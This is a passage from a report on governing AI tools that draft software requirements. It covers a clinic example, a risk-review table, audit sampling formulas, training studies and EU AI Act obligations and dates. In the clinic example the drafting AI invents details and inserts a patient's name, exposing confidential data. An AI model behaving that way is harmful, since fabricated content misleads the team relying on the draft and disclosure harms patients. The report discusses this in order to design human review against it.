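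A single survey from 2025 also cannot show whether teams are becoming more or less reactive. In firms that build AI, practice has changed over several years. Deng and colleagues found that early studies often described developers who investigated bias only after someone outside the firm complained. Some organisations told developers to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for problems. Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe regular testing, specialised jobs and internal audits. Most of this evidence compares different people in different firms, but one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and those practitioners also saw AI ethics gaining importance.

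Teams that draft requirements with AI may be at the earlier stage of the same process, so their governance may be reactive partly because the tools are new. This may not change by itself, since studies from 2024 and 2025 still reported too little time and too few staff for responsible AI work.

Missing owners and late rules are the best-supported explanations for reactive governance, because both recur in studies of different firms and kinds of work. There is much less evidence that teams knowingly trade accountability for productivity. The committee's criteria at XITASO suggest such a trade, but most of the other accounts describe people who lacked time, authority or knowledge, or who saw no risk.

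### What systematic governance would involve

A team like the clinic's could spend an afternoon sorting its AI tasks by how much harm a fault could do and how easily someone would notice it. It could then match the depth of review to the risk.

| Task for the AI | What could go wrong | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the wording of a story that staff wrote | A number changes or a "not" disappears | The product owner compares the two versions |
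| Draft a story from a meeting note | The AI invents details | The product owner looks for each detail in the note and asks reception about the rest |
| Draft a requirement that involves patient data | The software discloses confidential information | They do the same checks, get the data protection officer's approval and keep a provenance record |
| Rank the backlog | One group's needs lose out and nobody notices | The product owner and clinic staff rank it themselves |

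Teams cannot always sort tasks correctly in advance, as the clinic example shows. The meeting note mentioned only missed cancellations, so the team would have put the task in the second row. It belonged in the third row only after the AI added the patient's name. A team assessing risk beforehand cannot foresee everything a model will add, so even a well-governed team needs people who read the output and can move a draft into a stricter category.

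Training would work best with examples from the team's own backlog. Staff who have seen three invented time limits in AI drafts are more likely to question a fourth. General warnings about AI are easier to forget. Deng and colleagues found over 100 studies in which guidance was too abstract to apply in daily work.

Data rules govern what staff may paste into each tool and what a connected assistant may read. The clinic could let its assistant open meeting notes and the backlog but not patient records. This is least-privilege access, in which a tool can reach only what it needs for its task. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 73% of respondents chose it as a necessary safeguard for AI agents. About 47% wanted logs that nobody can alter, and the same share wanted data to be processed on the firm's premises or within the region.

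*AI for Requirements Engineering* also recommends regular audits of AI use, but doesn't describe one. For requirements, an auditor could take a random sample of approved stories and compare each with its source. The size of the sample determines how reassuring a clean result is. If a share p of approved stories is faulty, the chance of finding no faulty story among n of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest fault rate that a clean audit leaves reasonably possible:

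p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an audit of 30 stories finds no faults, the true fault rate could still be nearly 10%. With 100 stories, it could be about 3%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises every fault. A small team could audit every story that involves patient data and only a sample of the rest.

### How much of this is known to work

There is very little evidence that these measures lead to better requirements. *AI for Requirements Engineering* predicts that organisations with systematic governance will probably adopt AI in a more sustainable and trustworthy way, but the survey did not test this, and the researchers call for controlled experiments on specific practices. Research on responsible AI has the same gap. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

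An experiment by Nahar and colleagues offers some support for a particular kind of training. They asked 29 practitioners, most with no special commitment to responsible AI, to look for possible harms from AI systems. A language model supplied stories of what might go wrong. Some participants saw ordinary stories, and others saw stories the researchers had designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one of these, an algorithm postpones repairs to a building's accessibility lift because few people use it, until the lift traps the disabled employee who depends on it.

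People who saw the designed stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms and found about five times as many new categories of harm. These are large effects on attention, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone then built a safer system, and the researchers acknowledge that lasting changes in attitude could take years to observe. Vivid stories may also draw attention away from likelier harms to more dramatic ones. Still, the clinic could easily try the method. A story about a receptionist's phone lighting up with a patient's name while the patient's employer stands at the counter might work better than a slide about privacy.

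Some practitioners in the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues kept up their documentation because it counted towards their performance targets. Teams were also more willing to invest in documentation when customers asked for it or regulations required it. All eight product owners at XITASO used the approved chatbot, so giving staff a good approved tool may protect data better than rules like those at Gray Matter Technologies. However, two firms are too few to establish this, and Steghöfer chose the eight because they used AI.

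### What the EU AI Act requires

Regulation can persuade firms to invest in oversight, but the EU AI Act's human-oversight duties very probably do not apply to an ordinary AI tool for drafting requirements.

The European Commission describes the EU's AI Act as a set of risk-based rules for specific uses of AI. The Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, along with risk management, documentation and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III) or because of its role in a product covered by EU safety laws (Annex I). The examples of high-risk uses in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management, but not drafting software requirements.

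The product route is also unlikely to apply. It can cover AI that serves as a safety component, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows that term. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or automation are excluded. An assistant that turns meeting notes into user stories falls under this exclusion, even if the stories are for a medical device.

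A drafting assistant might count as a high-risk use in employment if it also assigned work according to people's past behaviour. The software that a team specifies can also be high-risk, even if the drafting tool is not. For example, a team might use AI to draft requirements for an AI system that ranks job applicants. The oversight duties would apply to the ranking system, so its requirements would have to cover how a person can monitor and overrule the ranking. If the AI left that out of the draft and the reviewer didn't notice, the finished system could break the law.

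The amendment, which is also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules as well. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the oversight duties. These are the current dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*:

| Rules | Apply from | Relevance to a tool that only drafts requirements |
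|---|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Apply to firms whose staff use the tool |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026, with a transition until 2 December 2026 for some existing systems that generate content | Mainly concern the tool's maker |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Very probably none |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | Very probably none |

Training is therefore the part of systematic governance that the Act most clearly requires of a firm that merely uses a drafting tool. The Act originally required firms to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the amendment requires them only to take measures that support AI literacy, partly because the stricter duty burdened smaller companies. The stricter duty already applied in the EU when 19 of the 32 adopters reported training in 2025. Some of the other 13 may have worked outside the EU,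 and enforcement did not begin until August 2026.
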